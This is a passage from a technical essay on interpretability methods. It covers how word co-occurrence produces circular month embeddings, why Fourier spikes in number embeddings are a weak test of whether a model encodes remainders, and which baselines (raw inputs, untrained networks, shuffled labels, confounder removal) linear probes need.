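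Slow waves also explain why linear probes work so well. A position x between −1 and 1 is a sum of sine waves:

x = (2/π)·[sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …].

If positions are spread evenly, the first wave accounts for 61% of the variance of x, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so it can reach a high R² by adding waves even if no component of the vector is proportional to the date. Karkada and colleagues prove a general bound on the probe's error for loops and grids. When they decoded the years 1900 to 2020 from Wikipedia embeddings, the error fell at the predicted rate.

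In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), PCA produces a circle even without an embedding method, when applied directly to counts of the twelve month names in a Wikipedia corpus.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the statistics it relies on. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, so that all 144 month-month entries of M became 0, and then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted co-occurrence values.

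The rest of the vocabulary still carries information about which months are close together in the year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Neighbouring months appear near hundreds of such words at similar rates, so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together.

The seasons can show this too if we add one word for each season, say "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". The new words follow the same pattern of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 with the seasons and with one another, and we set all the season-season entries to 0. For each wave with eigenvalue λ in the old matrix, the new one has a wave with eigenvalue λ(1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62λ. The two equal eigenvalues of 0.8 become 1.29. The seasons still lie on a circle, but its radius is 0.42 instead of 0.63.

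With real words, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, since they have no season. Adding more seasonal words improved the reconstruction. Karkada and colleagues prove that the effect strengthens as the vocabulary grows. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block always has 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary the deletion hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

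This robustness could mislead a researcher who suspected that the circle reflected word statistics. They might delete every sentence that mentions two months, find the circle intact, and conclude that the model must have learned the calendar in some other way, even though the deletion would have removed only a small part of the relevant statistics. However, Karkada and colleagues edited the counts behind word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on censored text.

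### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the argument from loops to any symmetry, meaning any group of rearrangements that leaves the co-occurrence values unchanged. Each group has its own basic patterns, called irreducible representations, and the embedding's coordinates are built from them. For a loop, these patterns are the sines and cosines above.

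They first repeated the result for months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average co-occurrence value at each distance predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry holds well but not perfectly. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual positions (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

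The second case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The relevant rearrangements are transposition, which shifts every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. Assuming that these leave the statistics unchanged reduces the co-occurrence table from 300 separate numbers to 19, which still capture 82% of its variance. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, both ordered by the circle of fifths. The prediction's cosine similarity with the actual embeddings was 0.98.

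The third case builds on an earlier finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. On a sphere, functions called spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. Storan and colleagues predicted that the models would also contain faster harmonics than the slow ones that form the sphere, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. For Mistral Large 2, the positions on the sphere had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones.

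The evidence that text statistics produced this sphere is weaker. Embeddings from four old stargazing guides gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. The researchers chose those four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky. In the general Wikipedia sample, which was 130 times larger than the guides, the correlation was only 0.01. The guides show that some text has the required statistics, and a simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a sphere as clear as Mistral's. Mistral's training data plausibly contained that much, but this is a guess. Storan and colleagues note that most families of words probably have no such symmetry.

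### The same formula in a lookup table

The formula for the months correctly describes the representation. It predicts the coordinates of months left out of the fit, and it predicts how the coordinates change when one month name replaces another. For example, changing "April" to "July" moves the vector a quarter of the way round the circle. Prediction and dependence, as those terms were used in the parcel example, both hold.

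But all of this is also true of word embeddings, which are a lookup table that stores one vector for each word. They have no later layers that could use the vector to add three months to April. A symbolic regression program given the month number and a coordinate would return the same cosine from the table as from a language model. So the cosine is not evidence that the language model does calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle, or that it does calendar arithmetic at all. The same caution applies to periodic patterns in number embeddings.

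For places and dates, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how far a lookup table can go. He fitted the same kind of linear probe to fixed vectors for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people, and to the activations of two language models. One set of fixed vectors averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each name. Another came from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. On the same held-out items the R² values were:

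| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they already separate places that share a name, while a language model has to work out which one is meant. Even so, they show that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the R². Llama-2 is still clearly better on places, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

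Most of the location information these probes recover is coarse. Predicting that each place sits at the average position of its true country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than the probes reach on any of the models. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, R² fell to 0.01 or less, which is close to the possibility that had worried Gurnee and Tegmark. But a new probe fitted to what remained still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.5. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy can't show that language models have a map, not that they lack one.

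A formula can also fit every measured point and have no meaning between them. The circle formula gives a position for "halfway between Monday and Tuesday", which might stand for Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for activations at such positions in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along its edge. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the weekdays formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context applied equally to all seven days. The sine and cosine describe how seven points are arranged, which is all that the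 co-occurrence theory derives.

Language models also change these representations in ways a lookup table can't. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" sits off the circle because the word is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when fitting the circle. Gemma has the same distortion when the prompt is only the word, but when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explain this, since they derived it for embeddings that ignore context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) argues more broadly that co-occurrence accounts explain a static shape but not how layers transform it, although it also finds that the average effect of attention across a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence. The theory also didn't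 cover hierarchical categories, such as kinds of animals, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) has since extended the approach to them.

Karkada and colleagues think the circles matter because models use their geometry to compute answers. They propose separate research programmes for how the shapes arise and how models use them, and their own evidence concerns how the shapes arise. On how models use them, they cite work such as that of Engels and colleagues, who edited activations to argue that models use the circles in calendar arithmetic. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a smaller test of this kind on dates. They fixed one neuron of Llama-2-7B at a series of values while the model completed the year in which a song, a film or a book was written, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. So that neuron affects the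 model's answers about dates, but a single neuron that makes later decades more likely could do this without the model having a timeline.

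## Do periodic number embeddings show that a model has learned remainders?

Periodic patterns in number embeddings raise the same question as the circle of months. If a model's vectors for 7, 17 and 27 have something in common, the model may have learned that these numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 10, which would help with arithmetic. Mathematicians write the remainder when n is divided by T as n mod T, so 27 mod 10 is 7.

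The usual evidence is a Fourier spectrum of the model's number embeddings. A language model first looks up an embedding vector for each token, and many models have a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Researchers put the vectors for these numbers in numerical order and apply the discrete Fourier transform. A spike at period 10 means the sequence contains more of the wave that repeats every ten numbers than of waves with slightly longer or shorter periods. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) goes as far as to call number representations "always sinusoidal", because probes built from sine waves recovered numbers well from the layers of six language models.

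In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They also found the spikes in a list of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

### Why number frequencies are periodic

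People use round numbers more often than other numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports 14,819 uses of 100 in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. It also reports that use falls steeply as numbers get larger.

A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce all three spikes. Suppose a list has a 1 at every multiple of 10 and a 0 everywhere else. Waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 all complete whole cycles in ten steps, so each can peak at every multiple of 10, and the transform has the same power at all three periods (and at 3⅓ and 2½). The spike at period 2 therefore doesn't require any difference between numbers such as 42 and 43.

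Weight tying, in which a model uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, may be one way that token frequencies affect embeddings. Fu and colleagues tied the vectors in the models they trained. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that prediction has the larger influence on tied vectors. Accurate prediction depends on how common each token is, and the lengths of the tied vectors varied with token frequency. Weight tying can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-V3 keeps the two sets of vectors separate and has the spikes too.

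### What the power at a period measures

Fu and colleagues prove that power at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read n mod T. The proof connects the spectrum to the averages of groups of embeddings.

Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for the N numbers from 0 to N − 1, where N is a multiple of T. Put all numbers with remainder r into one class, and let μᵣ be the average embedding of that class and μ the average of all the embeddings. Two quantities describe how the embeddings spread out:

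- Tr(S_B) = (1/T)·Σᵣ‖μᵣ − μ‖², the spread of the class averages
- Tr(S_W), the average squared distance from each embedding to its own class average.

(S_B and S_W are matrices that record the spread in every direction, and the trace, Tr, adds up their diagonal entries.) The transform at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N)·Σₙ e(n)·e^(−2πiνn),

and Φ_T is the total power, ‖F_ν‖², at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. These are the waves that repeat every T numbers.

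Such a wave has the same value at n and n + T, so it multiplies every member of a class by the same factor. The sum over all numbers therefore reduces to a sum over class averages:

F_(ℓ/T) = (√N/T)·Σᵣ μᵣ·e^(−2πiℓr/T).

A Fourier transform preserves total squared length up to a constant, so adding up the power for ℓ = 1 to T − 1 gives

Φ_T = N·Tr(S_B).

(One remark in the paper inverts this relation, but the lemma behind it has this form.) So Φ_T measures how far apart the class averages are, and doesn't depend on how widely a class's members scatter around their average.

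If Φ_T is 0, all the class averages are equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss. Researchers normally train classification probes with a convex loss, so a linear probe would learn nothing.

Fu and colleagues state this half of the theorem more strongly, writing that no linear probe can classify above chance. That isn't quite true of raw accuracy. Suppose the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −1, 0 and 1. The embeddings of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "odd if the embedding is above ½" classifies three of the four numbers correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about measures that rank examples.

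### The same power with and without readable remainders

For the other half of the theorem, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings that consist of a single number:

e(n) = A·r + B·m,

where r is the remainder and m the block index, which counts the complete groups of T below n. With T = 10, the number 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. Let N = 100 and A = 1.

The average embedding for remainder r is r + 4.5B, and the overall average is 4.5 + 4.5B. B cancels when we subtract the overall average from each remainder's average, so Tr(S_B) is the average of (r − 4.5)², which is 8.25. Φ₁₀ is then 100 × 8.25 = 825 for every value of B, even though the spread within each class, 8.25B², depends on B.

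| B | Φ₁₀ | Power at period 10 | Power at the two neighbouring frequencies | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 825 | 262 | 0.008 and 0.005 | 100% |
| 2 | 825 | 262 | 12.8 and 8.7 | 19% |
| 10 | 825 | 262 | 321 and 218 | 19% |

When B is 0.05, numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.45, those with remainder 1 lie between 1 and 1.45, and so on, so nine cut points separate all ten classes.

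When B is 10, the embedding is r + 10m, which equals n. A linear probe gives each class a score of the form wx + b and picks the highest, so it can pick each class on only one unbroken stretch of the number line. For the numbers 0 to 99, the best such probe predicts "0" for everything up to 90, then "1" for 91, "2" for 92 and so on up to "9" for 99. It gets 10 + 9 = 19 of the 100 numbers right. With 1,000 numbers, the best possible accuracy falls to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

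The case of B = 10 shows that Φ_T is not sufficient, but its spectrum has no visible spike, because the power declines smoothly through period 10. The intermediate case, B = 2, has a visible spike at least 20 times as high as its neighbours. The probe still can't exceed 19%, because numbers with different remainders have the same embedding. For example, 4, 12 and 20 all have the embedding 4.

The classes overlap only because the two terms share one axis. If the embedding stored r in one coordinate and m in another, a probe could ignore the second coordinate and read the remainder perfectly for any B. In a real embedding of about a thousand coordinates, a probe's success depends on whether the scatter within classes lies along the directions that separate them. The spectrum adds up power over all coordinates, so it doesn't show the direction of the scatter.

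### Spikes and probes in trained models

Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. These included a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent kind of recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time while updating a memory), and an LSTM (an older recurrent design). For each network, they trained linear probes to predict n mod T from the embeddings of 0 to 999, and tested the probes on numbers left out of the probes' training.

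They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification 100%:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 85% at T = 10 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

| Source of the embeddings | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for n mod 2 | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
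| Frequency of each number | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The frequency list is at a disadvantage because it has only one value per number, while the networks have 1,024. The LSTM has as many values as the transformer and had more power at period 10, but its Fisher discriminant (the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction) was about a hundred times smaller.

The theorem makes this result possible but doesn't fully explain it. A linear rule can nearly always sort 1,000 vectors with 1,024 coordinates into any ten groups, so a rule that separates the LSTM's remainders probably exists. But the rules the probes learned from some of the numbers didn't work on the rest. Testing on the remaining numbers is the more useful way to check whether the embeddings have a pattern.

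### Retraining on altered text

To find out where the spikes and the readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under several conditions, each of which removed some of the links between numbers and the surrounding text. The most drastic condition replaced every number token with one drawn independently at random, according to how often each number appears in the data overall. "Platform 7" might become "platform 100", but 7 and 100 remain as common as before. The surrounding text then can't help predict a number, so the model can learn only how common each number is.

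A milder version kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated documents. Other conditions left the text unchanged but let the model either look back over only a few tokens or connect only a few numbers with one another.

| Training condition | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original, with a context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
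| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Number sequences moved to other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn independently | Chance |

The spikes were nearly identical in all of these conditions. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce them, while learning the remainders depends on several kinds of context. The web page for *Convergent Evolution* calls spikes "a weak diagnostic" for this reason. Number frequencies may not be the only source of the spikes in the original transformer, however. By the identity above, any model whose class averages differ for a given period has power at that period, so a model that encodes remainders would have some even if all numbers were equally common.

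Retraining is a more direct test of where a pattern comes from than comparing spectra, but the result can be ambiguous if the pattern survives. The month embeddings still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted the month-month co-occurrences, because other words carried the same information. Drawing every number independently avoids this problem because it removes all links between the numbers and their context.

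Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to grammar and facts in *Under the Influence*. They train two models from the same initial weights, one on a full corpus and the other on that corpus minus every sentence that contains a chosen property. If only the first model learns the property, it learned it from those sentences. They note that this assumes the property comes from particular examples, whereas a model may also infer it from indirect evidence. In earlier work they cite, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and transformers still generalised to them from related constructions.

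The method also requires training a new model for each condition. This is affordable at 300 million parameters, but most people studying a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, can't afford it. Researchers therefore still infer the origin of the spikes in large models from small ones.

### Architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

Whether remainders are readable depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, as well as on the training text. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers. For n mod 10, the transformer reached a κ of 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW. The LSTM was also trained with AdamW, so the transformer's 72.1% is the fairer comparison, and the gap is still large.

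Making the LSTM shallower didn't help. In a later version of the paper, adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 85% for n mod 2 and 39% for n mod 10.

In models trained only on addition, remainders became readable in a different way, which depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. If each token holds three digits, the last token of 487,652 + 130,861 = 618,513 comes from 652 + 861 = 1,513. The model has to output 513 and carry the 1, so it must compute the sum mod 1,000. With either optimizer, transformers trained on such problems with up to nine digits had sharp spikes in their spectra, and probes read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted in a single token, the model had nothing to carry, the spectra varied with the optimizer and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

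In base 15, the probes could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes and 16 is not. Addition in base 16 also involves carrying, so carrying alone isn't enough to make remainders recoverable.

### Remainders or last digits?

The later version also includes probes on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 98% in all of them. These embeddings do encode the remainders, but the probes were needed to establish this.

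Even so, the word "remainder" may suggest more arithmetic than the probes found. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which also determines the remainders for 2 and 5. It doesn't determine the remainder for 7, where κ was near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3. A model could represent last digits as ten unrelated labels, without encoding that 9 and 0 are neighbours when counting. A linear probe would still succeed, and the spectrum would still have power at period 10, because both require only that the ten classes differ. Some models do encode more than the last digit, such as Llama-3-8B, where κ for division by 3 was 99.8%.

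Fu and colleagues tested the models trained on addition for the stronger structure, using a probe that must place the remainders in order around a circle. The probe classified 84% of held-out numbers correctly in models trained on nine-digit problems and 11% in models trained on single-token problems.

They also read remainders from the middle layers of pretrained models for numbers as large as 999,999, which take two or three tokens. The probes used the activation at the last token and again did very well on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues consider this a harder test because the last token doesn't identify the whole number. But it always contains the last digit, which is enough to determine these three remainders. The remainder after division by 7 depends on all the digits, and the probes stayed at chance on it.

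A successful probe shows only that the model encodes remainders. As evidence that remainders matter, Fu and colleagues trained two of their text models further on addition. The original model learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. However, the second model had missed everything that context can teach about numbers, so the difference could come from something other than remainders.

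In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found four numbers that their sine-wave probe decoded incorrectly in a small Llama 3 model. When they edited the embeddings of those numbers to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the model uses something in the pattern, but the edits changed how each embedding represented the whole number, not only its remainder.

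The same researchers found that OLMo 2 32B, which Fu and colleagues didn't list, was an exception to the apparently universal pattern. Its embeddings showed little sign of the waves, and the sine-wave probe did poorly on them, but the model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

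## What can be checked without intervening on the network?

Some comparisons take much less work than retraining a model or editing its activations, because they need only a second fit. The researcher repeats the fit on something that can't contain the supposed computation, such as the raw input, a network with random weights, or scrambled labels. If the second fit is about as good as the first, the first isn't evidence that the model performs the computation.

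A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, ran several of these comparisons on one network. SynFlowNet designs drug molecules step by step, joining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions, and its training rewarded molecules with a high drug-likeness score. The researchers recorded a vector of 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes for eleven chemical properties. The probes did well, with an R² of 0.996 for molecular size. For drug-likeness, the same kind of probe gave these results:

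| What the probe read | R² for drug-likeness |
|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.586 |
| The same network with random weights | 0.581 |
| Standard chemical descriptors, no network | 0.612 |

### The raw input

As in the test for world models, a fair comparison sets the probe on the network against an equally simple readout of the input, since a complex enough readout can compute whatever the network does. Ordinary chemistry software computes the descriptors in the table, which are counts of atoms, bonds and rings, plus a list of the fragments a molecule contains. A linear probe on these descriptors beat the probe on SynFlowNet for four of the eleven properties and never trailed it by more than 0.036.

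The result depends partly on how the researcher splits the data. Many of the molecules share a core structure, so a random split puts near-copies on both sides. When A S and colleagues kept each core structure on one side only, the descriptors' R² for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568. The network's score hardly changed, so it was then slightly higher than the descriptors' score.

Word counts play the same role for text. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether 22 language models encode how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. A classifier that used only the words in each claim scored 78.9, higher than the probes on the models' activations, and adding the activations did not improve the score for any model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found the opposite when it tested probes that predict which capabilities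 a query requires on queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

If a classifier does as well on the raw input as on the activations, the network didn't need to do anything to make the property readable. The network may still use the property. For example, a model judging a medical claim could rely on the same words that the classifier counted. If the classifier does better on the activations, the network has made the property easier to read, but training may not be the cause.

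### An untrained network

Suppose the input is a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a layer has two neurons with the random weights 0.7 and −1.3. Each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, 0.7x) and h₂ = max(0, −1.3x).

For every x, h₁/0.7 + h₂/1.3 = |x| and h₁/0.7 − h₂/1.3 = x. A linear probe on this layer therefore recovers |x| perfectly, while a linear probe on x itself has an R² of 0 for |x|. The layer passes the raw-input comparison even though it is untrained.

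*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives the general version, which follows from older work on random features. A linear probe can read any sufficiently smooth property of the input from a suitable random layer, with an error that approaches zero as the layer gets wider. In the paper's simulation, about 100 neurons were enough for a probe on a random network to reach an R² close to 1.

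A probe should also be run on an untrained network of the same architecture. For SynFlowNet, the probe scores for the untrained network were within 0.036 of those for the trained one on all eleven properties, and slightly better on molecular size. The scores therefore reflect the architecture and the atom features it receives. Only the trained network produces molecules with high rewards, so training did change it, but these probes can't detect the change.

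The trained network may still use the property despite such a match. In the two-neuron example, training could leave the random layer unchanged and add an output that computes h₁/0.7 + h₂/1.3. The network would then use |x|, although |x| was just as readable before training. SynFlowNet may likewise use molecular size when it chooses the next ingredient.

Trained networks often outperform untrained ones in this comparison. In *Reason to Play* (2026), activations of trained Qwen 3.5 models predicted the brain activity of people playing video games 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as those of untrained copies. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared trained vision models with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared some structure because they processed the same images, but that structure differed strongly from what the trained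 models had learned.

A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation. Méloux and colleagues propose using many, and turn the comparison into a significance test. The dead salmon in their paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that claims about neural networks need testing against an explicit alternative that could have produced the same finding. If that alternative is random weights, the researcher applies the whole method to B randomised networks and computes

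p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 randomised networks to pass. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

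What the test measures depends on the alternative chosen. To test for the coordinates of places in a small Pythia model, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, so the test measured what those layers add. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, but they call ruling out random computation "a very low bar".

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest a further check, which reverses the probe and predicts all the activations from the named variables, as a fitted formula does. In the two-neuron example, the best linear formula in x explains 73% of the variance of h₁ and h₂, even though a probe reads x from them perfectly. In the simulation, with 1,024 neurons, the two directions gave very different results:

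| Network | R² of the probe | R² in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.994 |

A high reverse R² means that the named variables account for most of the variation in the layer. A low one is harder to interpret because the check is linear. For example, a model that places the months on a circle would score poorly against a linear formula in the month number, even if it encodes the calendar accurately.

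### Shuffled labels

The simplest label control shuffles the labels among the examples and refits the probe. The shuffled labels have no real relation to the examples, so a score above chance on held-out data means that information about the test labels has leaked into the fit. A S and colleagues' probes passed this control. Given one molecule from each class, they ranked the pair correctly 49–52% of the time.

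This control can't detect a wrong variable. In the earlier example with two correlated variables, shuffling the activation breaks its link with both, so the control's R² falls to about 0 while the wrong formula keeps its R² of 0.90. Shuffling is more useful in symbolic regression if the researcher repeats the whole search on the shuffled values. The best score from that search shows how good a fit chance alone can produce.

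*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a stricter version to address a different concern, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can then succeed on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

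| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe is 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it can memorise nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can identify each word more easily from the first layer.

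Later work questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language, since a word such as "love" always gets the same tag, and that a pure memoriser is the best solution to it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective of the probes tested, although other evidence in the paper conflicted with that ranking. The likely reason is that the model's own representations help with the control task, so a high control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

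### Removing known confounders

The study of proposition counts controlled for sentence length by removing what length predicts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently.

They gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, split equally among three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then removed whatever a linear regression could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

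The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, because a probe for the benchmark would have given identical answers. But the fall to chance isn't evidence against separate kinds of reasoning either. Regressing on the benchmark subtracts the average activation of each benchmark's tasks, or slightly less because the regression included a small penalty. Every deductive task came from LogiQA, so this also subtracts the deductive average, and the same holds for induction and abduction. When all the classes have the same average, a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing, as the analysis of remainders showed. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if one of Qwen's neurons had output exactly 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction.

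Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove "genuine signal", and they leave for future work a milder test that removes only option count and response length. Option count alone doesn't seem to explain the probe's success, because it separated LogiQA from ARC tasks almost perfectly even though both have four options. It may have used vocabulary or subject instead. They also recommend comparing kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, which would avoid these differences between benchmarks. When they pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, this corrected wrong answers no more reliably than random pushes did (p = 0.286), but with at most 15 tasks, the test could have detected only a large effect.

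Removing a confounder can mislead even when the overlap is partial. Suppose the correlated variables from before, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.95, and the activation is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. x₁ explains 80% of the activation's variance. After the researcher removes what x₂ predicts from both x₁ and the activation, x₁ explains only 28% of the remaining variance. The researcher could easily conclude that the activation mostly followed x₂, even though x₂ plays no part in computing it.

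The conclusion also depends on which confounders the researcher controls for. After controlling for claim length, hedging and word frequency, the study of medical claims still found a correlation of 0.379 between the activations and the strength of the evidence, which was significant in all 22 models. After controlling for the word-based classifier's score, it found a correlation of 0.114, which was not significant in any model. The study concludes that the models represent nothing about the strength of the evidence beyond the words of the claim. But a claim conveys its strength through its words, so removing their effect also removes most of what a model could have learned from the text.

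Linear regression can also cause the opposite error, because it removes only the linear effects of a confounder. A probe that still succeeds afterward may be detecting the nonlinear effects that remain.

### Variables that drift together

Neuroscientists found a related problem in studies of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Many studies reported that some neurons there track an action's value, the reward the animal expects from it. In the usual model, the value Q of the chosen action changes after each trial by α(R − Q), where R is the reward received and α is a learning rate. Researchers estimated the values from the animal's choices and regressed each neuron's firing on these estimates.

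Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although chance should give just under 10%. They then paired real recordings with values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test still classified many neurons as action-value neurons: 36% in the motor cortex of a monkey, 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

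The cause is that values and firing rates both change slowly, so neighbouring trials are nearly repeats of each other. For two unrelated series whose successive values have correlations a and b, n trials carry about as much information about their relationship as

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

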